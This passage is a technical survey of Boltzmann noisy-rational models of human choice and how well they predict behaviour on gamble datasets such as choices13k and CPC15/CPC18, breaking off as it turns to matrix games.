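# How well noisy-rational models predict what people actually do

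## What noisy-rational models claim and how they are tested

A noisy-rational model is a mathematical description of human choice in which people tend to pick the option they want most, but err at random. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all use such models, most often a formula called Boltzmann rationality. Computer scientists mainly use it in programs that estimate what a person wants from a record of what that person did. A robot that helps someone in a kitchen needs such an estimate, as does a system that learns from people's ratings of its output.

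The estimate depends on an assumption about error. Suppose a woman walks to work by a route five minutes longer than the shortest one. If she never makes mistakes, she must like something about the longer route. If she often makes mistakes, a single walk is weak evidence of what she prefers. If she repeats the same mistake, perhaps because she learned the long route in her first week and never looked for another, a hundred walks are hardly better evidence than one. An observer can't tell from the walks alone which case is true.

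Researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that function from observed behaviour, given a model of how behaviour arises from reward. Behaviour cloning predicts people without using rewards, by training a model directly on recorded human actions to predict the next one. But Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, note that this takes a lot of data from the environment in question, and that the result may not carry over to another. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe how the study of decisions has long alternated between theories that apply everywhere and theories that predict accurately. A theory of perfectly rational people applies everywhere, since rewards alone determine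 what they will do, but it is false, and the simplest way to fix it is to add random error.

### The formula

Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an option *a* proportional to the exponential of its reward, with a constant β in front of the reward:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. The constant β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly choices follow reward. If two options have rewards 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the better option has a weight of about 2.7 and the worse a weight of 1, so the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. At β = 3 the better option's weight is about 20, and the person picks it about 95% of the time. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that at β = 0 every option is equally likely, and that as β grows without limit the person always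 takes the best one (or splits evenly between options that tie).

The predicted probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so rewards of 101 and 100 also give a 73% chance of choosing the larger at β = 1. Converting rewards from dollars to cents makes β a hundred times smaller for the same predictions, so it makes no sense to compare β between studies that measure reward on different scales.

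Much of what people do is a sequence of actions. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one route or one round of a game, and the formula extends to trajectories by adding up the rewards along the way:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and the action at each step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A step-by-step version of the model describes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and makes that probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after the action. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Q can assume either that the person's later choices will be as noisy as the present one or that they will be perfect. In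 the second case, the person may make a mistake now but plans as if she will make none later.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the same rule is called logit choice in statistics, softmax in neuroscience and quantal response in game theory, where it describes noisy choice given beliefs about the other player. For a choice between two items, it is the Bradley–Terry model, which people use to learn from preference comparisons.

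### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the rule in 1959. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) restates his form of it: every option has a positive value, and the chance of picking an option is its value divided by the sum of all the values. Using the exponential of the reward as the value gives Boltzmann rationality. Luce started from an axiom now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. In the example with rewards 1 and 0 at β = 1, adding a third option with reward 0 lowers the best option's share from 73% to 58% and the other original option's share from 27% to 21%, but the odds between those two stay at 2.7 to 1.

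In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option makes a fluctuating impression, a fixed value plus a random term, and that people choose whichever option impresses them most at that moment. Economists call this random utility. Thurstone gave the random terms a normal distribution. Holman and Marley later showed that if the terms instead follow a lopsided distribution, the double exponential, choices obey Luce's axiom exactly. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other distribution does this in experiments with sets of three. With pairs, other distributions also produce choices that obey the axiom, and even Thurstone's normal distribution gives almost the same choice probabilities. Experiments that offer only two options are therefore a poor way to find out what kind of noise people have.

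Computer scientists derived the trajectory version in a third way. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a probability distribution over behaviour that earns the same reward as the demonstrations and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The distribution with the greatest entropy under that condition has the exponential form.

The noise has a different meaning in each of these derivations. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) treats drivers as making perfect choices and attributes all the randomness to features of the route that the observer cannot see. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this model. Cundy and Filan cite a result by Ortega and Braun in which the formula is the best policy for someone who can put only limited effort, set by β, into finding out which action is good. Choice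 frequencies alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right. The difference still matters for inference, because a driver who avoids a road for a reason the observer cannot see has made no error to correct.

### What the formula commits its users to

Using the formula with a single β means accepting several claims, and an experiment can refute any one of them without refuting the others.

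In a noisy-rational model, errors must become less frequent as the stakes grow. The log odds of choosing the better of two options equal β times the difference in reward, so at β = 1 a difference of 1 gives 73% correct choices, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Someone who presses the wrong key one time in ten, whatever the stakes, does not fit the model.

The same β has to hold from one problem to the next. If some problems are harder to think through, the β that fits the easy ones will overstate how well people do on the hard ones. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that error also differs between people, depends on the setting, and changes as people learn or tire. Their position paper includes no experiment, but experiments can test the claim.

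Noisy-rational models also assume that errors are independent over time. Laidlaw and Dragan derive this from the trajectory formula, which implies that once the reward and the current state are known, earlier actions give no information about the next one. In their example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but the person takes A for four days. With a known reward, Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for day five with high confidence, although most people would bet on A. Repeated departures from the best choice in the same direction are called systematic suboptimality. To account for them, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies, so that the model treats a person as drawing one set of habits and keeping it.

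When the reward is unknown, the same assumption that errors are independent can make an observer too confident about what it is. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that A beats B by 1 and that B beats A by 1, and assumes β = 1. Each walk along A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.7. After four walks the observer is 98% sure that A is better, although the walker may have made one mistake and repeated it out of habit.

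Finally, the models assume that an option's reward is the only thing about it that affects choice. Gul and colleagues retell an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. A yellow bus, otherwise identical to the red one, is then added. Luce's rule predicts that the traveller will now take the train only a third of the time, even though the yellow bus offers no real new alternative to it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when options resemble each other in this way, as most routes through a town do.

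### Telling reward from error

Reward and error can't be estimated separately from choices alone. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, the difference in reward may be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Bierlaire's note shows that only the product of the scale (here β) and the utility weights can be estimated from choices, and statisticians usually set the scale to 1. This is harmless when ranking one person's options within one task, but it causes problems when trying to tell whether a second person cares less or makes more mistakes.

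The problem gets much worse when the form of the error is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more data could not help. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one some planner turns it into the observed policy. The woman on the long route may want to arrive early but be bad at finding routes, or she may want to arrive late and be good at finding routes.

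Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours the wrong explanations. Among the simplest are that she wants nothing and follows a fixed script, that her only wish at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and that she hates everything she does and always chooses what she hates most. Any sensible account of her also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the reward and the planner both reversed. The argument is partly informal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and a contrived language could favour the sensible account. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that some assumption about reward or error has to come from outside the behaviour.

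Unlike a robot in someone's home, an experimenter can often set the reward, either by paying for outcomes or by telling people what to aim for. Neither method fully determines what people want. Payment fixes the dollar amounts but not how much more a person wants twenty dollars than ten, so a test with gambles usually tests the noise and a utility curve together. People told to find a short path around an obstacle may still prefer to pass it on the left, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More*.

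A control condition can remove the need to know the reward. One group chooses between a left and a right route, and takes the left λ times as often as the right. If two more routes with the same reward as the right one are added, the formula (with β absorbed into the reward) predicts from λ alone that the left route's share will be λ/(λ + 3), or 25% when λ = 1. A second group then chooses among all four routes, and the share that takes the left one is compared with the prediction. The method still assumes that people like the new routes exactly as much as the right one, but this is a far weaker assumption than a complete reward function.

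### Measuring predictive success

The usual score for a model that gives probabilities is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what people did. Lower is better. For two options, a model that always answers 50% scores 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If people pick the better option 73% of the time, a model that predicts 73% scores 0.58, and no model that treats all these choices alike can do better. A model that predicts 95% scores 0.85, worse than always answering 50%, because people often make choices it considered very unlikely. A Boltzmann model with the right rewards but too high a β can therefore score worse than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan report that in some environments Boltzmann rationality predicts no better than random guessing.

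A cruder score is the share of problems in which the model predicts the majority choice. Every β above zero ranks the options in the same order, so the 73% model and the 95% model score the same. The score therefore tests the rewards but does not measure the amount of noise.

Neither number means much without a floor and a ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine the two into one measure, completeness:

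$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

The naive rule is typically random guessing. The ceiling is a lookup table, which uses no theory and predicts what people in the training data mostly did on each problem. All scores are based on choices outside the training data. In the example above, a model that predicts 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.62 and a completeness of about 66%.

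Comparing a model with the ceiling can completely change how good it looks. When 179 students priced 50 lotteries, the leading theory, cumulative prospect theory, predicted their prices with a mean squared error of 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58, and the error of the naive rule (here the lottery's average payout) was 103.81. The theory was therefore 95% complete, although its error looks poor on its own. The remaining error came mostly from disagreement among the students. Predicting that disagreement would require information about each student, which would also raise the ceiling.

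Completeness also depends on which problems the experimenter chose. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one model of play in matrix games was 68% complete on a broad set of 359 games, and 97% complete on 175 games in which one action was far better than the rest against a random opponent. Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table also requires many answers to each problem. When there are too few, researchers often use a trained neural network instead. If the network's accuracy is below the true ceiling, every theory looks more complete than it is.

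A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible. If each option in a single choice set has its own free reward, the Boltzmann formula can reproduce any choice frequencies above zero. Its completeness is then 100%, but the experiment has not tested it. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore adds a second measure, restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes restrictiveness as a check on how well a model can imitate synthetic data. If a model fits almost any made-up data set, its fit to the real data is weak evidence for it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) objects that completeness scores only the best-fitting parameters, and proposes a version that scores a theory over all the parameter values it proposes, weighted by their probability under the theory. This matters in practice for Boltzmann rationality because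 a robot that meets a new person has to start with some β before it has any of her choices to fit.

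## Choices between gambles

A gamble with stated prizes and probabilities is about the simplest choice an experimenter can give people, since nearly everything that could affect the reward is on the screen. Psychologists and economists have tested theories on gambles for decades, but influential papers relied on a few dozen problems, and the largest data set before 2019 had fewer than 300. With so few problems, it is hard to tell whether one theory outperformed another by chance.

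### The choices13k data set

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, introduced choices13k, a collection of 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems. Each problem offers a choice between gamble A, which has at most two outcomes, and gamble B, which pays a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise runs a lottery that can have several prizes. In some problems, participants can't see B's probabilities. Bourgin and colleagues drew the problems at random from about 100,000 that a computer procedure had generated. Earlier experiments had usually studied one anomaly at a time, using problems chosen to reveal it, so a theory's success on them was a poor guide to how well it would predict choices between ordinary gambles.

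The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024), all of them came from the United States and had completed at least 500 earlier tasks, with 95% of their work accepted. After the experimenters excluded those who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, 14,711 people remained. Each person faced 20 problems and made two blocks of five choices in each. In 16 of the problems, after each choice, the screen showed what the person had won and what the other gamble would have paid.

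Workers earned $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of the reward from one randomly chosen trial, or no bonus if that reward was negative. A worker who cared only about money should therefore have ignored the size of every loss. Such a worker should always have chosen an even chance of winning or losing 100 over a sure zero. Workers had no money at risk, so if stated losses deterred them, they were reacting to the numbers on the screen.

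On average 16 people answered each problem, so the recorded shares are rough estimates. If 70% of all workers would pick gamble A, the share among 16 who each choose once will typically differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points. Repeated choices by the same people reduce this error somewhat, but no theory can predict the rest.

### What goes into the exponent

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues compared theories of choice on 9,831 of the problems, excluding those with hidden probabilities or without feedback. They fitted each theory to about 9,000 problems, tested it on the other 1,000 or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

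Most of the theories work in two steps. They give each gamble a value *V*, then turn the values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, using *V* in place of the reward. They share the same kind of noise and differ only in how they calculate *V*, so comparing them tests what should go into the exponent. The comparison can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives, because every problem has only two options, but it does test whether a gamble has the same value whatever the other option is. If it does, and 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, then βV differs by 1 within each pair. It must therefore differ by 2 between A and C, which means 88% must choose A over C.

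The simplest candidate for *V* is expected value, the average payout over many plays:

$$V = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Here the gamble pays *x* with probability *p*, and the sum runs over its outcomes. Expected utility theory replaces each payout with a utility *u*(*x*), since a second hundred dollars may be worth less to someone than the first:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Economists have proposed many formulas for *u*. To test how well expected utility can predict choices whatever the formula, Peterson and colleagues had a small neural network learn the curve that predicted them best. With a quarter of the data, the learned curve predicted choices better than every classic formula. It looks much like the curves economists had proposed, in that it flattens as payouts grow and treats losses differently from gains. Expected utility with this curve predicted the majority choice in 81.41% of problems.

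Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces the probabilities with decision weights π(*p*):

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\, u(x_i)$$

In prospect theory, people typically give small probabilities too much weight and count losses more than equal gains. The theory thus describes systematic departures from optimal choice, and the Boltzmann formula adds random error. When the curves for probabilities and for gains and losses were both learned from the data, prospect theory predicted 82.33% of majority choices. The learned weights were too high for medium and low probabilities, but by much less than in most earlier studies.

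Bourgin and colleagues printed a sample screen with a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.6, 44 with probability 0.1, 48 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.2. Suppose the alternative is a sure 16. The gamble's expected value is 19.8, so with β = 0.1 the formula predicts that 59% of people will take it.

If utility is the square root of the payout, the sure 16 has a utility of 4. The gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 6.63 + 0.1 × 6.93 + 0.2 × 7.07, or 3.37. With β = 1, only 35% take the gamble. Suppose prospect theory uses the same square root but counts a 10% chance as 15%, a 20% chance as 25% and a 60% chance as 58%. The gamble is then worth 4.38, and 59% take it. Expected value and prospect theory make the same prediction here for different reasons, so choices on this problem could not show which theory is better.

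The weights in the example add up to 1.13, so the gamble gains value just because its good prizes are listed separately. Tversky and Kahneman later fixed this in cumulative prospect theory, which weights the chance of winning at least a given amount. Suppose the 40% chance of at least 44 counts as 42%, the 30% chance of at least 48 as 34%, and the 20% chance of 50 as 25%. The prizes 44, 48 and 50 then get weights of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.25, and the prize of 1 gets the remaining 0.58. The gamble's value falls to 3.50, and the predicted share falls to 38%. Peterson and colleagues found that the cumulative version predicted better than the original on samples the size of earlier experiments, which may explain its popularity, but slightly worse on the full data.

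### When one gamble changes the value of the other

Peterson and colleagues then dropped the requirement that payouts be multiplied by weights and added up. They let a neural network compute *V* in any way from a gamble's payouts and probabilities, as long as it ignored the other gamble. This improved predictions more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had. Such a network can violate the independence axiom of expected utility, which is a different condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and some third gamble to a coin toss between B and the same third gamble.

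The largest improvement came from a network that took both gambles as input and directly output the probability of choosing A. It predicted 84.81% of majority choices. This is evidence of context dependence, since a model that values each gamble separately could not do as well.

Peterson and colleagues tested which part of the context mattered by letting prospect theory's two curves change with different pieces of information. Predictions hardly improved when utility could depend on the other outcomes of the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could depend on the outcomes of both gambles. Adding the probabilities of both gambles helped only a little more.

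The final model in the study, a "mixture of theories", has two utility curves and two weighting curves. For each problem, a network that takes both gambles as input sets how much to use each curve. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, while the other penalises losses more. One weighting curve leaves probabilities as they are, and the other inflates small ones. The mixture predicted 84.15% of majority choices, nearly as many as the unconstrained network, and needed less data. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the result as a modified prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context.

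The mixture handles problems separately when one gamble dominates the other. A gamble dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and a better chance for at least one amount. Prospect theory did badly on these problems, so the mixture ignores the gambles' values there and predicts a fixed rate of mistakes, learned from the data. The Boltzmann formula cannot give a fixed rate, because it makes mistakes rarer as the difference in value grows.

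### How much better the better theories are

The gap between 81.41% and 84.81% is about 34 problems per thousand. But the share of majority choices predicted correctly doesn't reflect how large the predicted majority is. It is also misleading when people are almost evenly split, because chance then decides which gamble gets the recorded majority, and even a perfect theory will often predict the wrong one.

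Squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual shares, is more informative. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) reports both scores for a series of formulas on choices13k. The formulas come from symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas instead of fitting the parameters of a given one. The program builds formulas from payouts, probabilities and arithmetic operations, keeps those that predict well for their length, and uses a language model to suggest improvements. It then applies the Boltzmann rule to each formula's output.

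| Formula in the exponent | Majority choices predicted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 50.4% | 0.0488 |
| Expected value | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| Expected utility | 81.3% | 0.0221 |
| Prospect theory | 82.4% | 0.0200 |
| Prospect theory with an asymmetric comparison | 81.1% | 0.0190 |

Replacing expected utility with prospect theory increases how often the model predicts the majority choice correctly by only about one percentage point, but it cuts squared error by about a tenth. The typical distance between the predicted and true shares falls from 14.9 to 14.1 percentage points, compared with 22 for always predicting an even split. The formula in the last row uses one set of curves for the amount by which A is better and another for the amount by which B is better. It has the lowest squared error in the table but predicts fewer majorities correctly than prospect theory.

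These numbers also give a rough estimate of completeness. Bourgin and colleagues' best neural network had a squared error of 0.0091. If that is close to the lowest achievable error, expected value is about 58% complete, expected utility 67% and prospect theory 73%. The estimate is rough because some of the network's test problems had hidden probabilities. Still, 73% is far below the 95% that Fudenberg and colleagues found for cumulative prospect theory when students priced 50 lotteries.

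Hong and colleagues say their program rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. That is weak evidence for either theory, because the language model already had knowledge of the literature and its instructions addressed it as an expert in behavioural decision models. Their version of prospect theory also fits separate curves to gamble A and gamble B, so its slight lead over Peterson and colleagues' 82.33% means little.

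Searching for readable formulas can also be computationally infeasible. Reichman and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever a model must take a required form, even if an accurate model of some other form is easy to find. Their example is a rule that chooses between cars by counting the important features each one has, where every feature either matters or doesn't. Finding the right list of features can take impractically long, but a computer can quickly find a rule that predicts as well if each feature can have any weight. The weighted rule is harder to read as an explanation.

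### BEAST and the prediction competitions

Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 established theories from the literature, and none beat prospect theory. A separate model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), did better than its rivals when data were scarce but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew.

BEAST has no utility curve and no decision weights. According to the model, a person chooses A if the following sum is positive:

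$$[\text{BEV}_A - \text{BEV}_B] + [\text{ST}_A - \text{ST}_B] + e > 0$$

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value. ST is the average of a few payouts the person imagines, and *e* is random error. The error is normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, and BEAST makes it smaller when one gamble dominates the other. BEAST simulates thousands of people who differ in how noisy they are, how many payouts they imagine and how they imagine them.

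In BEAST, people can imagine payouts in four ways, which can favour different gambles. In a choice between the gamble from the earlier example and a sure 16, someone who treats all prizes as equally likely expects an average of 35.75 and gambles. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome compares 1 with 16 and takes the sure 16. Someone who wants to avoid immediate regret also takes it, because it pays more than the gamble 60% of the time. Someone who cares only about whether the payout is a gain or a loss has no preference. BEAST therefore explains a split between the two options partly by differences in how people imagine the payouts, which a Boltzmann model with a single β would treat as noise.

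BEAST served as the baseline in two open tournaments, CPC15 and CPC18. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second. The combined data held 694,500 decisions by 926 people, most of them students at two Israeli universities. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 more, which they could not see until the deadline had passed. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 entries in time. Some teams submitted more than one model, and many submitted none.

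The winning entry, by Bourgin, Peterson and three colleagues, combined theory with machine learning. It gave a decision-tree algorithm a description of each problem, BEAST's prediction for it, and features for the separate tendencies that BEAST assumes. All seven entries that combined the two used the predictions of BEAST or a close variant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second, and its error was not significantly higher than the winner's.

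Plonsky and colleagues express a model's accuracy as the number of people you would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. That number is about 24 for the winner, 23 for the runner-up and 15 for the entry without theory. The winning algorithm did worse when they later retrained it without BEAST's predictions, or without the separate features.

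On choices made before any feedback, BEAST had a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for the older cumulative prospect theory with random error. The comparison was not quite even, because BEAST's parameters had been fitted to more data, including choices after feedback. Without random error, cumulative prospect theory had a squared error of 0.1406, about seven times as high as with it. A theory that predicts everyone will choose the same gamble has a large error whenever people choose differently, so including noise matters more here than the difference between BEAST and prospect theory.

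Theory improves predictions most when data are scarce. Bourgin and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate BEAST and then adjusted it to human choices. On the CPC15 test problems, its squared error was 0.0053, against 0.0088 for the tournament's winner and at least 0.055 for standard algorithms trained on the bare problem descriptions. On choices13k, with only 1% of the training data, pretraining on BEAST's predictions reduced the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the training data, the two errors were practically the same, at 0.00947 and 0.00945.

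*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the journal version of the tournament study, recommends basing predictions on theory even when data are plentiful. Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning models on large data sets. BEAST-GB keeps the theory as an input, so the theory can still help as data grow, whereas a network that starts by imitating BEAST can lose what it learned as it adjusts to new data. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky instead rewrite BEAST as a differentiable function, so that standard machine-learning methods can fit its parameters directly.

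### From online workers to laboratory students

Peterson and colleagues tested every theory on problems it had not been fitted to. They also repeated their main findings on 1,000 problems with a new group of participants, again recruited online. Neither step shows that a model fitted to online workers will predict the choices people make in a laboratory.

Thomas and colleagues tested this by training models on one data set and scoring them on another. For laboratory choices they used CPC15, with 446 students and 150 problems, and CPC18, which adds new problems and new students from the same two universities. The students made 25 choices in each problem, compared with ten for the online workers. They received a show-up fee plus the payout of one random trial, on average about 45 shekels in CPC15. Because CPC15 is too small to train a neural network from scratch, Thomas and colleagues first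 trained the network to imitate BEAST, as Bourgin and colleagues had done. The table gives mean squared errors on test problems.

| Model | Data used for fitting | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0098 | 0.0076 | 0.0253 |
| Bourgin and colleagues' network | CPC15 | 0.0053 | 0.0064 | 0.0277 |
| The same network with added noise | CPC15, noise from choices13k | 0.0143 | 0.0148 | 0.0153 |
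| Bourgin and colleagues' network | choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0238 | 0.0130 |
| Peterson and colleagues' network | choices13k | 0.0201 | 0.0224 | 0.0133 |

The network trained on CPC15 did almost as well on the new laboratory problems of CPC18, but its error was about five times as high on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k did well on unseen problems from that set and worse on both laboratory sets. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the laboratory and choices13k participants behaved differently, an effect they call dataset bias. Overfitting to particular problems can't explain the gap, since the networks trained on choices13k had not seen its test problems either.

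The data sets share too few problems to compare people's choices directly, so Thomas and colleagues gave the choices13k problems to both networks and looked for what predicted the difference in their answers. The raw description of a problem explained 12% of the variance in that difference. Adding simple quantities such as the difference in expected value raised this to 49%, and adding features from the psychological literature raised it to 58%. The best individual predictors all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. As that advantage grew, so did the gap between the networks, with the one trained on online workers predicting that a smaller share of people would choose the better gamble.

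The choices themselves show the same pattern when one gamble dominates the other. In one example from Thomas and colleagues, gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. The chance of winning at least $14 is 95% with A and 90% with B, the chance of at least $90 is 90% with both, and the chance of $96 is 90% with A and 85% with B. A dominates because it is always at least as likely as B to pay a given amount or more. In CPC15, between 84% and 100% of people picked the dominating gamble in nearly all such problems. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

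The gambles in this example have nearly equal expected values, $87.70 for A and $87.30 for B, so at β = 0.1 per dollar the Boltzmann formula predicts that only 51% of people will choose A. If people choose the dominating gamble much more often than that in such problems, they must either be comparing the two gambles directly or be less noisy when the comparison is easy. In the second case, β varies with the problem, a possibility researchers have also tested in matrix games.

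Thomas and colleagues then asked whether extra noise could turn laboratory behaviour into online behaviour. In their model, a proportion *g* of the online workers guess. The rest choose like the laboratory students, but with their log odds multiplied by a factor *f* below 1:

$$P_{\text{online}} = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,\sigma\!\left(f \cdot \log\frac{P_{\text{lab}}}{1-P_{\text{lab}}}\right)$$

Here σ is the function that turns log odds back into a probability. The best fit had *g* = 0.276 and *f* = 0.62. If 95% of students choose the better gamble, the log odds are 2.94. Multiplying by 0.62 gives about 1.84, so the model predicts that 86% of the workers who are not guessing will choose that gamble. Including the guessers lowers the predicted share to 76%.

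In a Boltzmann-rational model, multiplying the log odds by 0.62 is the same as reducing β by 38%. The workers who guess have β = 0, so a single β for the whole group would be too high for them and too low for most of the workers.

The two noise parameters reduced the network's error on choices13k from 0.0277 to 0.0153, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on that data. Thomas and colleagues fitted both parameters to choices13k, so this wasn't a test on wholly new data. But two parameters are too few to fit thousands of problems individually, so the improvement is good evidence that the main difference between the groups is noise. The model still doesn't explain all the online choices. Even if every student chose the better gamble, it would predict that only 86% of online participants would do so, and some observed shares are well above that. With only about 16 people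 per problem, chance could produce some of them.

The cause of the extra noise is still unclear, because the two groups differed in pay, country, number of trials and setting. Thomas and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether online participants are less attentive than laboratory ones. Some of the difference between the networks' predictions may also come from BEAST, because the laboratory network was first trained to imitate BEAST, which already assumes less noise for dominated gambles. The observed choices in dominated problems do not depend on BEAST.

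### What the re-analysis changes

The re-analysis undermines the idea that a network trained on choices13k has learned a general theory of risky choice. Thomas and colleagues quote a commentary on the original study that suggested machine learning could take over inventing theories. Peterson and colleagues had been more cautious, and wrote that human ingenuity would still be needed. The fixed rate of mistakes on dominated gambles now looks like the least general part of their mixture model, because they fitted it to online workers and it would be too high for the students in CPC15.

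The ranking of theories on choices13k still holds, because every theory was tested on the same noisy participants. It is not yet known whether the ranking also holds in the laboratory. Thomas and colleagues transferred only flexible models, not expected utility or prospect theory with learned curves, and they leave the transfer of the more constrained models to future work.

Their noise model raises a doubt about the evidence for context dependence. If a quarter of the workers guess, the share that picks the better gamble levels off at about 86%, however good that gamble is. A network that takes in both gambles can learn this plateau, but a Boltzmann model that values each gamble separately can't produce it. Some of the network's advantage could therefore come from guessing, even if neither gamble changed the value of the other. Refitting prospect theory with a guessing rate would show how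 much.

Guessing does not seem to be the whole explanation. Peterson and colleagues also fitted the mixture of theories and prospect theory to each participant separately, so a person who guesses gets a β near zero and need not distort the fit for anyone else. The mixture still predicted better, with a squared error of 0.058 against 0.063 for prospect theory. This improvement of about 8% is too small to settle how much of the mixture's group-level advantage comes from real context dependence.

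### The same gamble presented differently

People's choices can also change when the same gamble is described differently. Hong and colleagues also ran an experiment with about 2,600 online participants, who decided which of two customers should get a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Each sale paid a fixed amount. Half the participants saw only these percentages. The others also saw the resulting chances of making no sale, one sale or two, so each option looked to them like an ordinary gamble.

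Short formulas based on each customer's chance of buying after the promotion predicted choices well among participants who saw only the percentages. One of them, which also used the size of the increases, had a squared error of 0.0323. When Hong and colleagues applied this formula to participants who had also seen the chances of each number of sales, the error rose to 0.0569, not much lower than the 0.0642 of a constant prediction. Adding a prospect-theory value for the displayed gamble, fitted to this second group, reduced the error to 0.0278.

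The extra information did not help people earn more. Both groups chose options with about the same expected number of sales.

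## Choices in two-player matrix games

In a two-player game, each player has to guess how likely the other is to choose each action, whereas in a gamble the probabilities are shown on the screen. A choice based on a bad guess can look just like a noisy choice, so a model of play in games has to describe what people believe about each other as well as the errors they make.

The simplest case is a 2×2 matrix game. Two people each choose between two actions without seeing what the other does, and a table gives both payoffs for every combination. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, print this example from their experiment:

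| | Column player chooses C | Column player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Row player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff in points, and the second is the column player's.

### From beliefs to choice probabilities

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own action. In this game, it is an equilibrium for the row player to choose B and the column player to choose C. Switching to A would cut the row player's payoff from 34 to 17, and switching to D would leave the column player with the same 2 points. Because the column player loses nothing by sometimes choosing D, the game has other equilibria, but the row player chooses B in all of them. The theory therefore predicts that every row player will choose B.

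Level-k models drop the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is level-0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is level-1, and so on. Quantal response drops the assumption that players always choose the best reply, and applies the Boltzmann formula to expected payoffs instead:

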